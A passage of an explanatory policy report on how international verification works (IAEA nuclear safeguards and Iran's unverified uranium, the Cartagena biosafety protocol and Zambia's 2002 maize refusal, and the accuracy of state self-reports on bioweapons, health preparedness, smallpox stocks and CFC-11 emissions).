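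In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their safeguards agreements. A state with a protocol also reports on its uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, and every building at a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already at the site, and can take environmental samples. With these powers they could have entered the other buildings at Tuwaitha. They would still have needed a clue to find an undeclared Iraqi factory elsewhere.

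The IAEA looks for such clues by evaluating the state as a whole, as well as checking each facility's nuclear material accounts. Its analysts work out how a country could obtain material for a bomb and what traces each route would leave. They then compare the country's declarations with inspection results, trade records, scientific papers, satellite images and information from other governments. For example, if a country imports the special steel used in centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but declares no enrichment, the analysts will want to know why.

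This approach is better suited to finding a hidden weapons programme like Iraq's, but it leaves more to the analysts' judgement. Anyone can check the subtraction in a material balance, but two competent analysts may disagree about whether a purchase of steel is suspicious. Russia and some other members have objected that the secretariat could treat similar states differently for political reasons. Members without their own analysts can partly protect themselves by asking for the criteria in advance and checking that the IAEA applies them to every state.

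### States that qualified for an exemption on their own word

The IAEA also used to excuse many small countries from most checks. Its small quantities protocol, standardised in 1974, was meant to save money in countries with little or no nuclear material. The original version suspended most of the detailed procedures in a safeguards agreement, as long as the country stayed below limits such as ten tonnes of natural uranium and had no nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor.

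The procedures it suspended included the initial report on the country's nuclear material and the inspections that would have confirmed that report. The IAEA therefore had to take the country's word that it qualified. A tax office would have the same problem if it excused people with low incomes from filing returns, because it would need those returns to know who had a low income.

The Board decided in 2005 that the original text was a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a revised one. The revised protocol restores the initial report and the right to inspect. A country that has or plans a nuclear facility cannot use it. But each country has to agree to the change, and some still have not. The IAEA no longer draws any safeguards conclusion for those countries, partly because so much time has passed since the Board's decision.

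This mattered in Saudi Arabia, which was building a research reactor while it still had a small quantities protocol. It gave up the protocol only in 2024. Most of the remaining countries probably have nothing worth hiding. The lack of a conclusion means only that the IAEA has no adequate basis for one, and better-trained inspectors could not change that.

### What the annual conclusions mean

Once a year the secretariat tells members what it has concluded about each state. For 2024 the IAEA drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, but these conclusions varied widely in strength.

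| Conclusion for 2024 | States |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
| Declared material remained in peaceful activities; Additional Protocol in force, but evaluation of possible undeclared material unfinished | 61 |
| Declared material remained in peaceful activities; no Additional Protocol in force | 31 |
| Material in selected facilities of the five nuclear-weapon states remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as agreed | 5 |
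| Particular items under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan remained in peaceful activities | 3 |
| No conclusion, because of an original small quantities protocol | 15 |

Only the first row, which the IAEA calls the broader conclusion, covers undeclared as well as declared material. Before 1991, Iraq would have looked much like the 31 states in the third row. A delegate who hears that the IAEA reached a conclusion for 92% of states therefore needs to know which conclusion it reached.

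Even the broader conclusion cannot prove that a country has no secret programme. As Rasheed (2026) explains in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, the IAEA confirms that declared material remains in peaceful use and that it has found no indication of undeclared material or activities. The strength of this assurance depends on how hard the IAEA looked and how likely it was to detect anything undeclared. The IAEA also reduces some routine checks in states that have earned the conclusion, such as the United Arab Emirates. That frees inspectors for harder cases, but it makes an early mistake more serious.

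The results for 2025 were similar except in Iran. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that the IAEA again drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and had not finished evaluating 63 others with an Additional Protocol. Ukraine did not receive the broader conclusion because conditions beyond its control kept inspectors from some of its declared material. Inspectors still did enough work there for the IAEA to draw a more limited conclusion, and they found no sign that anyone was diverting material to weapons.

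The IAEA could not draw any conclusion about nuclear material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities, including its stockpile of highly enriched uranium. The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna (2026), noted this in *Agenda item 5(c)*, a statement on the Agency's report for 2025.

### How the IAEA lost sight of Iran's uranium

Until June 2025 the IAEA knew a great deal about Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimated the stockpile on 13 June 2025 at 9,874.9 kg, including 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of this more highly enriched material, which contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Uranium enriched to 60% needs relatively little further enrichment for a weapon, and no other non-nuclear-weapon state under the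 NPT has produced it.

The Agency knew much less about other parts of the programme. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol and the modified Code 3.1, and since then inspectors have had no access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges. Iran had also failed to convincingly explain undeclared nuclear material and activities at three locations, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The Agency assessed that the locations were part of an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

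On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the new plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

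In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending its cooperation with the IAEA. In September the two sides agreed on a procedure for new inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. Iran did let inspectors into facilities that the bombing had spared. By February 2026, Newsday reported, inspectors had visited each of these at least once, except a power plant under construction. But they could not visit the bombed sites, and Iran did not report what had happened to the nuclear material there.

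The IAEA had to rely on commercial satellite images to monitor a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. In February 2026 it told Iran that the images showed regular traffic at the entrance, though they could not show what the vehicles were carrying. The Agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran replied that they had been illegally attacked and that it could not carry out safeguards normally while threats continued. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again. In the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

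Iran and the IAEA disagree about why inspectors cannot return. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes Iran's ambassador telling the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". The IAEA's Director General has said there is no technical reason to keep inspectors out. Some of the tunnels may well be dangerous, but that cannot explain why Iran has supplied no written report on its uranium. Iran's president said in September 2026 that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which suggests politics is a large part of the obstacle.

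Iran has a reason for secrecy even if it does not intend to build a bomb. It might fear that telling the IAEA where its remaining uranium is would lead to another attack there. In the models of inspection, an honest state loses little by admitting inspectors. After two rounds of bombing, Iran may not believe that, and a larger penalty for refusing inspectors might not change its mind.

The IAEA had the same instruments, laboratories and methods in the weeks after the attacks as before them, so a loss of expertise did not cause this failure. Its inspectors could identify and weigh the uranium again if Iran showed it to them. Australia can operate a research reactor and Fiji cannot, but neither can use the IAEA's reports to find out how much enriched uranium Iran has left.

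But a long enough access gap can create a knowledge gap. Inspectors normally verify this kind of material about once a month, and by November 2026 they had not done so for well over a year. The IAEA (2025) warned that the longer it went without verifying Iran's stocks, the greater the risk that it would be unable to give assurance about them. If the bombing scattered or buried some of the uranium, inspectors who return may find less than 440.9 kg and have no sure way of telling whether the rest is under the rubble or in a secret store. The problem is worse because inspectors have also gone years without access to the centrifuge workshops, so they cannot say how many machines Iran could have installed elsewhere.

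### Why members without nuclear experts can rely on the system

When inspectors do have access, a government without nuclear specialists can make sense of their findings partly because the hazard is a physical quantity. Two competent laboratories in rival countries should get nearly the same mass and enrichment for the same sample. A diplomat who knows that 25 kg of uranium-235 is a significant quantity can see why 265 kg matters. An "IAEA for AI" would need a similarly clear quantity to measure.

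Members also share an expert secretariat, and a Board member with no reactors receives the same confidential reports as the United States. But a state can refuse particular inspectors, which can reduce the expertise of the people who inspect it. In 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, as its agreement allowed.

The laboratories provide a further check. The IAEA has its own laboratories near Vienna and also sends environmental samples to a network of others in member states. It codes the samples so that a laboratory does not know which country they came from, and has more than one laboratory analyse important ones. It also sends the laboratories test samples whose contents it already knows. Members can ask for the results of both checks.

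Finally, the IAEA receives information from other states, which may have spy satellites, informants and records of exports. After Iraq, it is hard to see how the Agency could search for secret programmes without such help. But only a few countries can collect most of this information, and they choose what to pass on. Iran has repeatedly made this objection, arguing in a note to the Agency that without "verifiable, authentic and technical evidence" the IAEA would reach politically motivated conclusions.

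The objection is weaker when inspectors can test the information for themselves. In 2018 Israel's prime minister publicly accused Iran of keeping a secret nuclear warehouse at Turquzabad, in Tehran. Israel is hostile to Iran, but the IAEA did not have to take its word. Inspectors took samples at the site in 2019, and laboratories found uranium particles in them. The IAEA can also reject false leads, as it did in 2003 when it recognised that letters about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium were forgeries.

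The greater danger is that powerful states will not report cheating by their allies. Laboratory tests can refute a false accusation, but inspectors cannot take samples from a building that nobody has told them about. A member with good satellites has strong reasons to report on its rivals and little reason to embarrass an ally. If allies and rivals cheat equally often, the IAEA will therefore find more cheating among the rivals, even if its analysts treat all the evidence fairly.

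Sources that no single government controls reduce this bias. The Agency now buys its own satellite images, and the Additional Protocol requires the same declarations from allies of powerful states as from their enemies. South Korea, an American ally, brought its protocol into force in 2004. A few months later it admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium in 2000.

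Powerful members also have influence through money and equipment. The IAEA's regular budget pays for inspections, but developing new inspection methods depends heavily on extra contributions from members and other partners, according to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*. A rich government can therefore help decide which methods the Agency acquires. Donors also include lesser powers such as Australia and the United Arab Emirates, which both run support programmes.

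The treaty itself contains a more serious inequality. The IAEA does not inspect the weapons programmes of the five nuclear-weapon states, which accept safeguards only at facilities they have volunteered. States without nuclear weapons therefore rely on the system mostly to watch one another. Most of them accepted this when they joined, but it gives them reason to doubt the motives of a nuclear-armed state that accuses another state.

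A delegate whose government has no intelligence service can still ask which parts of a finding depend on another government's documents, and whether the rest would be enough without them. This is fairly simple to answer for Iran's missing uranium, because Iran itself had declared the 440.9 kg or supplied the records behind the estimate, and the Agency's inspectors had verified nearly all of it.

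## How does a country decide on a modified organism it cannot test?

The Cartagena Protocol, a supplement to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, has 173 parties but, unlike the IAEA, no shared inspectors, so officials in the importing country have to decide for themselves whether a modified organism may enter. The hazard is also harder to measure than uranium, because a modified maize plant's effect on wildlife depends partly on the local insects, weeds and farming methods.

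### One import, step by step

Suppose a seed company in Brazil wants to sell a new insect-resistant maize in a small African country, and both countries are parties to the Protocol. Because farmers will plant the seed, the first shipment has to go through the Protocol's full procedure, called advance informed agreement. The *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Centre for International Law, 2000) requires Brazil to notify the importing country in writing or make the company do so. The notification must describe the plant, the genetic change and the intended use, and include an existing risk assessment, the plant's legal status in Brazil, and the result of any notification to other governments. Brazil must also make the company legally responsible for the accuracy of this information.

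An official who knows no biology could sensibly start with what other governments decided.

The importing country has 90 days to acknowledge the notification and say whether it looks complete. Under Article 10 of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, it has 270 days from receiving the notification to reach a decision. It can approve the import, attach conditions, refuse, ask for more information or extend the deadline. Days spent waiting for information from the company do not count toward the 270. The country must give reasons unless it approves the import unconditionally.

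A country's silence does not count as consent, even after both deadlines have passed, unless it agreed in advance that the shipment could go ahead if it had not responded within a set time of at least 90 days. This may be the most valuable rule in the treaty for a ministry with a single biosafety officer, because an unread file has the same effect as a refusal.

### Who assesses the risk

Article 15 requires the importing country to make sure someone assesses the risk before it decides. The country may require the exporter to do the assessment, and may charge the cost to whoever submitted the notification. The assessor first identifies new characteristics that could cause harm, such as a toxin in the leaves that might kill harmless butterflies as well as pests. The assessor then estimates how likely and how serious each harm would be, combines these estimates into an overall risk, and recommends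 whether the country can accept or manage it.

These rules relieve a poor country of the expense, but they also let a company that wants to sell seed assess its own product. To check the company's assessment, the country can look for other governments' assessments of the same plant in the Biosafety Clearing-House, an online database that the Protocol created. Parties must post their final decisions there, with summaries of their regulators' risk assessments. A company can keep some commercial data confidential, but not the summary of the risk assessment. The database narrows the access gap, though an outside scientist may need the underlying data to tell whether a summary is fair.

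Only part of one country's assessment is useful in another. Modified maize grain has much the same composition wherever it grows, so regulators do not need to repeat a feeding study on rats in every country. Maize has wild relatives in Mexico but none in Africa, so an African regulator can ignore much of what a Mexican assessment would have to cover. But many African farmers save seed from local varieties and need to know whether pollen from the new maize will reach those varieties. An assessment written for Iowa, where nearly all farmers buy fresh seed every year, would hardly cover that question.

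An official should not simply count approvals either. If thirty governments relied on the same company's file, their approvals provide little more evidence than one. Some posted decisions may also have no risk assessment attached. The Biosafety Clearing-House's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* measures progress partly by the share of decisions that come with a risk assessment report and the share of listed organisms for which a detection method is available.

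### The lighter procedure for grain

Most international trade in modified organisms is in grain and beans for food, animal feed or processing. Under the Protocol, a party that approves such a crop for its own market must announce this on the Clearing-House within 15 days, but exporters do not have to notify each importing country. Other countries have to notice the announcement themselves and decide under their own laws. A developing country without such a law may declare that it will decide on first imports within 270 days, after a risk assessment.

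If a country fails to decide in time on modified grain, its silence means neither consent nor refusal, so an overstretched ministry lacks the protection it has against unwanted seed. The shipping documents for a mixed cargo may state only that it "may contain" modified organisms, so the country needs a laboratory to find out what is on board.

### Officials without laboratories

In a 2022 decision, the Protocol's parties noted that almost all of them had permanent staff to administer biosafety, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity, though having such staff does not mean a country can assess a modified plant. When delegates reviewed the Protocol in August 2026, Vanuatu, speaking for the Pacific island states, noted that almost three quarters of the parties had insufficient national funds for biosafety or none. Peru observed that 80% still lacked the capacity to identify modified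 organisms. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026) also records the delegates' conclusion that important gaps remained in assessing and managing risks and in detecting the organisms.

Laboratories need more than equipment to detect modified organisms. A laboratory usually tests grain by looking for a known stretch of inserted DNA, so it needs the sequence and a certified sample for comparison. The delegates said these samples are hard to get, especially for newly commercialised organisms. A country with well-trained technicians could still be unable to identify a new crop because it cannot get the sequence or the sample.

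Most of the evidence on capacity comes from governments' reports about themselves. According to a Convention on Biological Diversity document, 135 parties, or 78%, had filed their fifth national report. The other 38 probably include many of the countries with the fewest staff, which would make the average look too good. But a government that hopes for funding has a reason to stress what it lacks. The review's indicators mostly count things such as qualified staff and access to guidance, and do not measure whether a country's decisions were sound.

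Governments have tried two main ways of filling the expertise gap. One was a roster of experts, set up around the time they adopted the Protocol in 2000 to advise developing countries on request, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity. Governments nominate the experts. Because a nomination is weak evidence of skill, the parties added minimum qualifications in 2008. Countries seem to have made little use of the roster.

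The other approach was training. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, paid the UN Environment Programme to help more than 120 countries draft biosafety laws and procedures. In 2006, the fund's evaluation office found that this support had helped countries join the Protocol and begin carrying it out, but that the training in risk assessment was mostly introductory. A short course might teach officials to spot a missing study, but it will not give them an ecologist's expertise.

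The delegates who met in August 2026 recommended regional networks of risk assessors who would review one another's work. That could suit small countries, since a neighbour with similar crops and wildlife is likely to have the most relevant assessment. The delegates found it harder to agree on funding. Developing countries wanted direct and dedicated funding for biosafety, while Norway and the European Union called for further discussion of the wording. At the October conference in Yerevan, Armenia, parties adopted eight decisions under the Protocol on a single day, according to EconoTimes' *COP17 Plenary Adopts 14 Decisions as Cali Fund Talks Continue* (2026). The conference also negotiated a decision on how to assess the risks of modified organisms, which the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026)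 lists among the conference's scientific results.

### Zambia refuses American maize

Zambia had to make such a decision in 2002, when drought had left about 2.3 million Zambians severely short of food (Mantell 2002). The United States offered maize through the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, and some of it was genetically modified. American grain handlers routinely mixed modified and unmodified maize, so separating the two would have been difficult.

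The Protocol did not come into force until 2003, and the United States has never joined it. Zambia therefore had no notification file to read or deadline to meet. It also had no regulatory system for evaluating modified organisms, according to *Africa's response why Africa should reject GE contaminated food aid*, a text republished by GMWatch, which campaigns against modified crops.

Zambia's government held a national debate, in which almost everyone spoke against the maize. On 16 August President Levy Mwanawasa stopped the distribution of modified food already in the country. Times Higher Education's *Debate is 'suppressed' as Zambia turns down GM food* (2002) reports that Zambian scientists said they lacked the expertise to judge its safety and the resources to monitor it. So the government sent a team of scientists and economists to question experts at laboratories and regulators in South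 Africa, Europe and the United States, according to GMWatch's *ISIS on the GM food aid crisis*. The team judged the safety studies inconclusive and recommended refusing the maize as a precaution. The agriculture minister, Mundia Sikatana, announced on 29 October that Zambia would refuse it, citing scientific uncertainty, according to SADOCC's *Zambia* (2002).

Supporters of the maize could point out that American regulators had approved it and that Americans had eaten it for years without known harm, while hunger was an immediate danger. Andrew Natsios, the head of the American aid agency USAID, accused environmental groups of endangering millions of lives by encouraging African governments to refuse the maize. IATP's *USAID and GM Food Aid* (2002) quotes him and replies that the American government and the biotechnology industry were exploiting the famine.

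Zambian opponents of the maize had a better argument than their accusation about motives, which was that many Zambians ate maize at most meals. Americans ate much less of it directly, so their years of experience were weaker evidence about its safety in a Zambian diet. That was a good reason to want another study, though it was not evidence of harm. Opponents also noticed that the UN had done little independent checking before reassuring Zambia. The World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization admitted that they had not formally assessed modified foods themselves, and the UN relied on donors' certification that the food was safe, according to an account from the Third World Network. The UN's reassurances therefore repeated the exporter's judgement.

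Sending the mission was a reasonable way to try to evaluate the maize indirectly. Its members heard from American officials, who wanted Zambia to accept the maize, and from Europeans, who had less reason to promote it. But some of what they heard in Europe was political advice about who should decide. GMWatch's *European nations back Zambia's stand on GM food* (2003) reports that the mission noted a general view there that countries receiving aid should make their own decisions with information from donors. That advice would be equally good whether the maize was safe or dangerous.

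The choice of team was a bigger weakness. Two University of Zambia scientists had argued for modified food in the national debate, but the state broadcaster cancelled their part in a televised discussion and the government left them off the mission. They would have had a reason to bring up favourable evidence that the others overlooked or dismissed.

Zambia also had commercial reasons to refuse. GMWatch's *Scientists Zambia should maintain stand on GMOs/GM ruling sparks fears* (2003), a repost from a Lusaka newspaper, reports the mission's warning that modified imports could destroy the export market for organic and unmodified maize. According to the political scientist Robert Paarlberg, as retold in a University of Pittsburgh lecture slide, British supermarkets telephoned Agriflora, a vegetable exporter in Lusaka, to warn that its sales of organic baby corn were at risk, and Agriflora and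 other exporters took the matter to President Mwanawasa. Paarlberg believes the official talk of toxicity hid the actual reasons. That seems too strong, because the mission's report mentioned exports openly, although the minister based his announcement on scientific uncertainty.

Several of Zambia's neighbours faced the same choice. Zerbe (2004), in *Feeding the famine*, counts Malawi, Mozambique and Zimbabwe among the governments that rejected the American maize, but Mantell reported that Malawi and Zimbabwe were willing to take it if it was milled first. Milled maize cannot grow, so milling removed the risk to local varieties without anyone having to estimate it. But milling cost money, and flour spoils sooner than whole grain. It also did not address possible harm from eating the maize, one of Zambia's stated worries.

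The World Food Programme had to look for other food for Zambia. It is hard to say how much harm the refusal did because, as Zerbe explains, HIV/AIDS, debt, poor government and failing public services also contributed to the wider crisis.

### Precaution as a decision rule

Zambia's argument closely resembles Article 10.6 of the Protocol. Under that article, uncertainty due to insufficient scientific information about how much harm an organism could do "shall not prevent" the importing country from acting to avoid or reduce that harm. The country may refuse the organism without proving it dangerous. Some people conclude that precaution allows a state to regulate what it cannot evaluate.

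A country using the Protocol's full procedure still has to ensure that somebody carries out a risk assessment, even if the result is uncertain. The annex on risk assessment also cautions against treating missing knowledge as a sign of any particular level of risk. Article 10.6 covers gaps in scientific knowledge, so it fits less well when good studies exist but a ministry has nobody to read them. An exporter could hardly prove, though, that this was why the ministry refused.

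Even where the law allows a refusal, the government still has to work out whether refusing is wise. Suppose that a new seed would bring farmers $10 million a year for ten years, but there is a 5% chance that it will instead bring no benefit and do $300 million of lasting damage. Approving it now is worth, on average,

0.95 × $100 million − 0.05 × $300 million = $80 million.

If the country waits a year while others grow the crop, and then knows for certain whether it is harmful, the average rises by $5.5 million to $85.5 million (0.95 × $90 million). If it waits a year, learns nothing and then approves the seed, the average falls by $9.5 million to $70.5 million. If it never approves the seed, it gets nothing.

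A country without its own scientists can therefore benefit from waiting if others are monitoring the crop and the country keeps up with their findings. Governments do not always keep up. Kenya banned imports of modified food in 2012, after a French study reported tumours in rats fed modified maize. The journal retracted the study a year later because the results were inconclusive, but Kenya's cabinet did not lift the ban until 2022.

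Waiting made much less sense for food aid, because people were already hungry. A cautious government that distrusted every estimate of the risk might have compared the worst outcomes instead. If it refused the maize and no other food arrived, people would starve. The most useful facts were then how much unmodified grain the World Food Programme could find and how soon it could deliver it. Officials could investigate both without a geneticist.

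A country can ban a variety of modified maize as a precaution, without knowing whether it is dangerous, but it cannot keep the maize out unless its inspectors can recognise it. In the late 1990s, farmers in southern Brazil planted large areas with modified soya smuggled from Argentina while it was still illegal in Brazil, and the government later legalised the crop. The August 2026 review listed porous borders and poorly equipped laboratories among the reasons countries struggle with illegal shipments.

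The Protocol's wording also gives governments a reason to present other motives as scientific ones. Article 26 lets them consider social and economic effects, but only those that arise from an organism's impact on biological diversity. A government worried about supermarket contracts would find it hard to justify that worry under the article, and easier to present it as a concern about toxicity or wildlife. Trade law gives governments another reason to do this, as the dispute over modified crops at the World Trade Organization later showed. The International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity (2026) has asked for Indigenous knowledge and social, cultural and territorial concerns to count openly alongside scientific criteria. That would make the politics more visible, but exporters would fear that governments could use such broad criteria to refuse almost anything.

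An outsider can test a government's sincerity by asking what evidence would change its mind and whether it treats similar products the same way. A ministry that rejects modified maize because nobody has studied heavy consumption should be willing to consider a study of it. Article 12 of the Protocol provides for this to a limited extent. An exporter with relevant new scientific information can ask the importing country to review its decision, and the country must reply in writing within 90 days, with reasons.

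## How accurate are self-reports when nobody inspects?

Hardly anyone has checked what governments report about their own biosafety capacity. In a few other fields, outsiders later checked governments' reports against independent evidence. Some reports were roughly right, many were optimistic, and one government had left out a weapons programme with tens of thousands of employees.

### Declarations about biological weapons

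The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, forbids its 189 parties to develop, make or keep biological weapons. It has no inspectors and no organisation like the IAEA. Since 1987 the parties have instead sent one another annual declarations, called confidence-building measures. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a declaration covers laboratories, biological defence programmes, disease outbreaks, the publication of research, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories.

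By 12 September 2025, 108 parties (57%) had filed a declaration for the previous year. The highest total for any year was 113. The Implementation Support Unit has four staff and no mandate to check what it receives. It tells governments in *How to submit* that a late declaration is much better than none. The public can open a declaration on the unit's *CBM Report Submissions* page only if the state that wrote it has agreed. Shearer, Potter and colleagues write in *BWC confidence building measures* that there is little analysis of the declarations and some doubt about whether they are complete and accurate.

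Other governments can infer little from a missing declaration, because the state may have no laboratories worth declaring or nobody free to fill in the forms.

The Soviet Union filed false declarations. It had helped to write the convention, then built up a secret weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian medicine maker. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992.

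In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. In 1992 a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson visited the city and mapped where the victims had been shortly before they fell ill. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, and animals had died further along the same line. This pattern fit an accidental release from the laboratory and could not be explained by contaminated meat. To find it, the team needed access to the victims' families, which they got only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

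Germs would be harder to inspect than uranium. The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a few cells can become a large stock within days, so inspectors could not account for the material by quantity as they do with uranium. Talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of companies and defence laboratories.

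In 2022 the parties set up a working group whose agenda again included verification. The group failed to agree on a final report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025). By August 2026 negotiators had settled most of the text, but CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) notes that they had only five working days left. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The last session is set for 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. Even an agreement would not bring inspectors soon, because negotiators were still deciding what later discussions of verification might cover.

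### How governments score their own health systems

States' reports on their epidemic preparedness are easier to test, because many governments have also let outsiders assess it. Each year, the 196 states bound by the International Health Regulations must score their own ability to detect and contain disease. They may also invite a joint external evaluation, in which visiting experts work with national officials and publish the result. These evaluations should happen every four or five years, according to Razavi, Collins and colleagues (2021) in *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities*.

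In Sierra Leone, officials responsible for human health, animal health, the environment and national security agree on the annual scores at a two- or three-day workshop. *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan* describes small groups that discuss the evidence for each score before everyone meets to approve it. WHO and other foreign partners help. The process is fairly serious, but the officials who assign the scores also run the services being scored.

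*Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compared 108 pairs of self-assessments and external evaluations from 93 states, each pair from the same year between 2016 and 2023. On a scale of 0 to 100, governments scored themselves 13 points higher on average than the external teams did. External teams award one of five levels, each worth 20 points, so the average gap was about two thirds of a level. The gap was 8 points in Europe and 23 in South-East Asia.

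Self-assessments are better at ranking countries than at showing how well prepared they are. *An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations (IHR) core capacity scores* reports correlations of 0.51 to 0.79 between matched self-scores and external scores. Squaring these figures shows that one score accounts for 26% to 62% of the variation in the other. A correlation does not measure exaggeration that all countries share. It would be 1 even if every government scored itself exactly 20 points above its external score.

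The average gap between the two kinds of score has narrowed, from 20 points in 2016–2017 to 8 in 2018–2020 and 6 in the latest editions of the two tools, from 2022–2023. Bishowkarma and colleagues think a new scoring scheme, in which a country earns each level step by step, probably helped. It is harder for an official to claim a level whose conditions the country plainly fails to meet than to say the country has "good surveillance".

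Part of the improvement may not be real. The earliest self-assessment did not use the five levels, which made the first comparison rougher, and different countries took part in each period. In the latest editions, 25 of 28 matched scores showed no statistically significant difference, but the comparison used only 22 evaluations, and a sample that small could easily miss a moderate gap. Everyone who wrote the study works for WHO, which runs both assessments. Governments that never invite an evaluation are missing from the data and may exaggerate more than those that do.

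The external scores can also be wrong. Bishowkarma and colleagues acknowledge that there is no gold standard for measuring preparedness, and that studies found no clear link between either set of scores and how countries fared in the COVID-19 pandemic. Many other things affected the death toll, so this does not prove that the scores are worthless. But a government and its external evaluators could agree that a country has a good emergency plan and both be wrong about whether anyone would follow it. External evaluation reduced the bias in self-reporting, but it did not establish how prepared countries actually were.

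### Inspecting the last smallpox stocks

WHO goes further with smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980. Only two laboratories, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and VECTOR in Russia's Novosibirsk region, may keep the virus. WHO must inspect both every two years and publish its reports with sensitive details removed, according to its *Variola virus repository safety inspections*.

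WHO (2018) describes a five-day inspection of a laboratory in Atlanta in May 2017. The inspectors came during annual maintenance, after staff had decontaminated the laboratory, so they could enter areas that are usually hard to reach. They examined equipment, stock records, floor plans and training files, and two of them entered the long-term virus store. Two representatives of the Russian laboratory observed the inspection but had to leave when the inspectors discussed their conclusions. Such observers are useful to the many governments that have no high-security laboratory, because they understand the work and have a strong incentive to notice if inspectors are too lenient with a rival.

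The published report grades each problem by urgency. Priority 1 means that an improvement is advisable, priority 2 that the laboratory must act in good time, and priority 3 that it must act immediately. The inspectors found no priority 3 problems. They found that trainers had not consistently signed the training records, and they kept one earlier finding open partly because they had not received a document they had requested about fumigating hospital rooms. Readers who know no virology can follow such problems from one report to the next and see whether the laboratory has dealt with them.

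The timing also meant that the inspectors saw nobody working with the virus. To make up for this, they chose a piece of archived security footage and used it to check whether staff had followed the written procedure for moving material.

The inspections continue, with a visit to VECTOR in November 2025 and one to Atlanta that ended on 1 May 2026. WHO (2026) again found nothing in Atlanta that needed immediate correction and asked for a plan to deal with smaller problems. But the schedule has slipped. WHO lists no inspection of VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, a period that included the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

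WHO can inspect only the stocks it knows about. In July 2014, according to ContagionLive's *Is the U.S. a Pandora's box of laboratory biosafety failures?*, American officials announced that vials of smallpox virus had turned up in a cardboard box in a refrigerator at the National Institutes of Health. The vials probably dated from the 1950s, and some of the virus was still alive. The United States had declared that its only stock was in Atlanta, and had apparently believed it. A penalty for lying would not have corrected that declaration, because the officials who made it did not know it was wrong.

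### The factories that the atmosphere gave away

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to stop making the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Governments report their own production each year, and from 2006 the total they reported for CFC-11 was almost zero. The gas still leaked from old foam and equipment, but that supply was shrinking, so scientists expected the amount in the air to fall faster and faster.

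After 2012 the decline slowed by about half, as Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) showed in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*. They could work out the emissions from an equation that resembles the one nuclear inspectors use:

emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the amount remaining.

The air held about 5.3 million tonnes of CFC-11 in 2016. Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys about one part in 57.5 each year, or about 92,000 tonnes. But the total was falling by only about 23,000 tonnes a year, so global emissions must have been about 69,000 tonnes a year. Using a more careful model, Montzka and colleagues estimated emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014–2016, up from 54,000 for 2002–2012, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year.

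They then looked for explanations other than new production. Three separate measurement systems showed the same slowdown, so a faulty instrument was unlikely. Changes in air circulation could have accounted for at most half of the apparent increase in emissions, because the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50%. For old foam to explain the increase, it would have had to leak twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier. The remaining explanation was new production that no government had reported. Air samples from Hawaii suggested that the source was in eastern Asia, because from 2012 onwards the samples with the most CFC-11 also had the highest levels of other industrial gases from that region.

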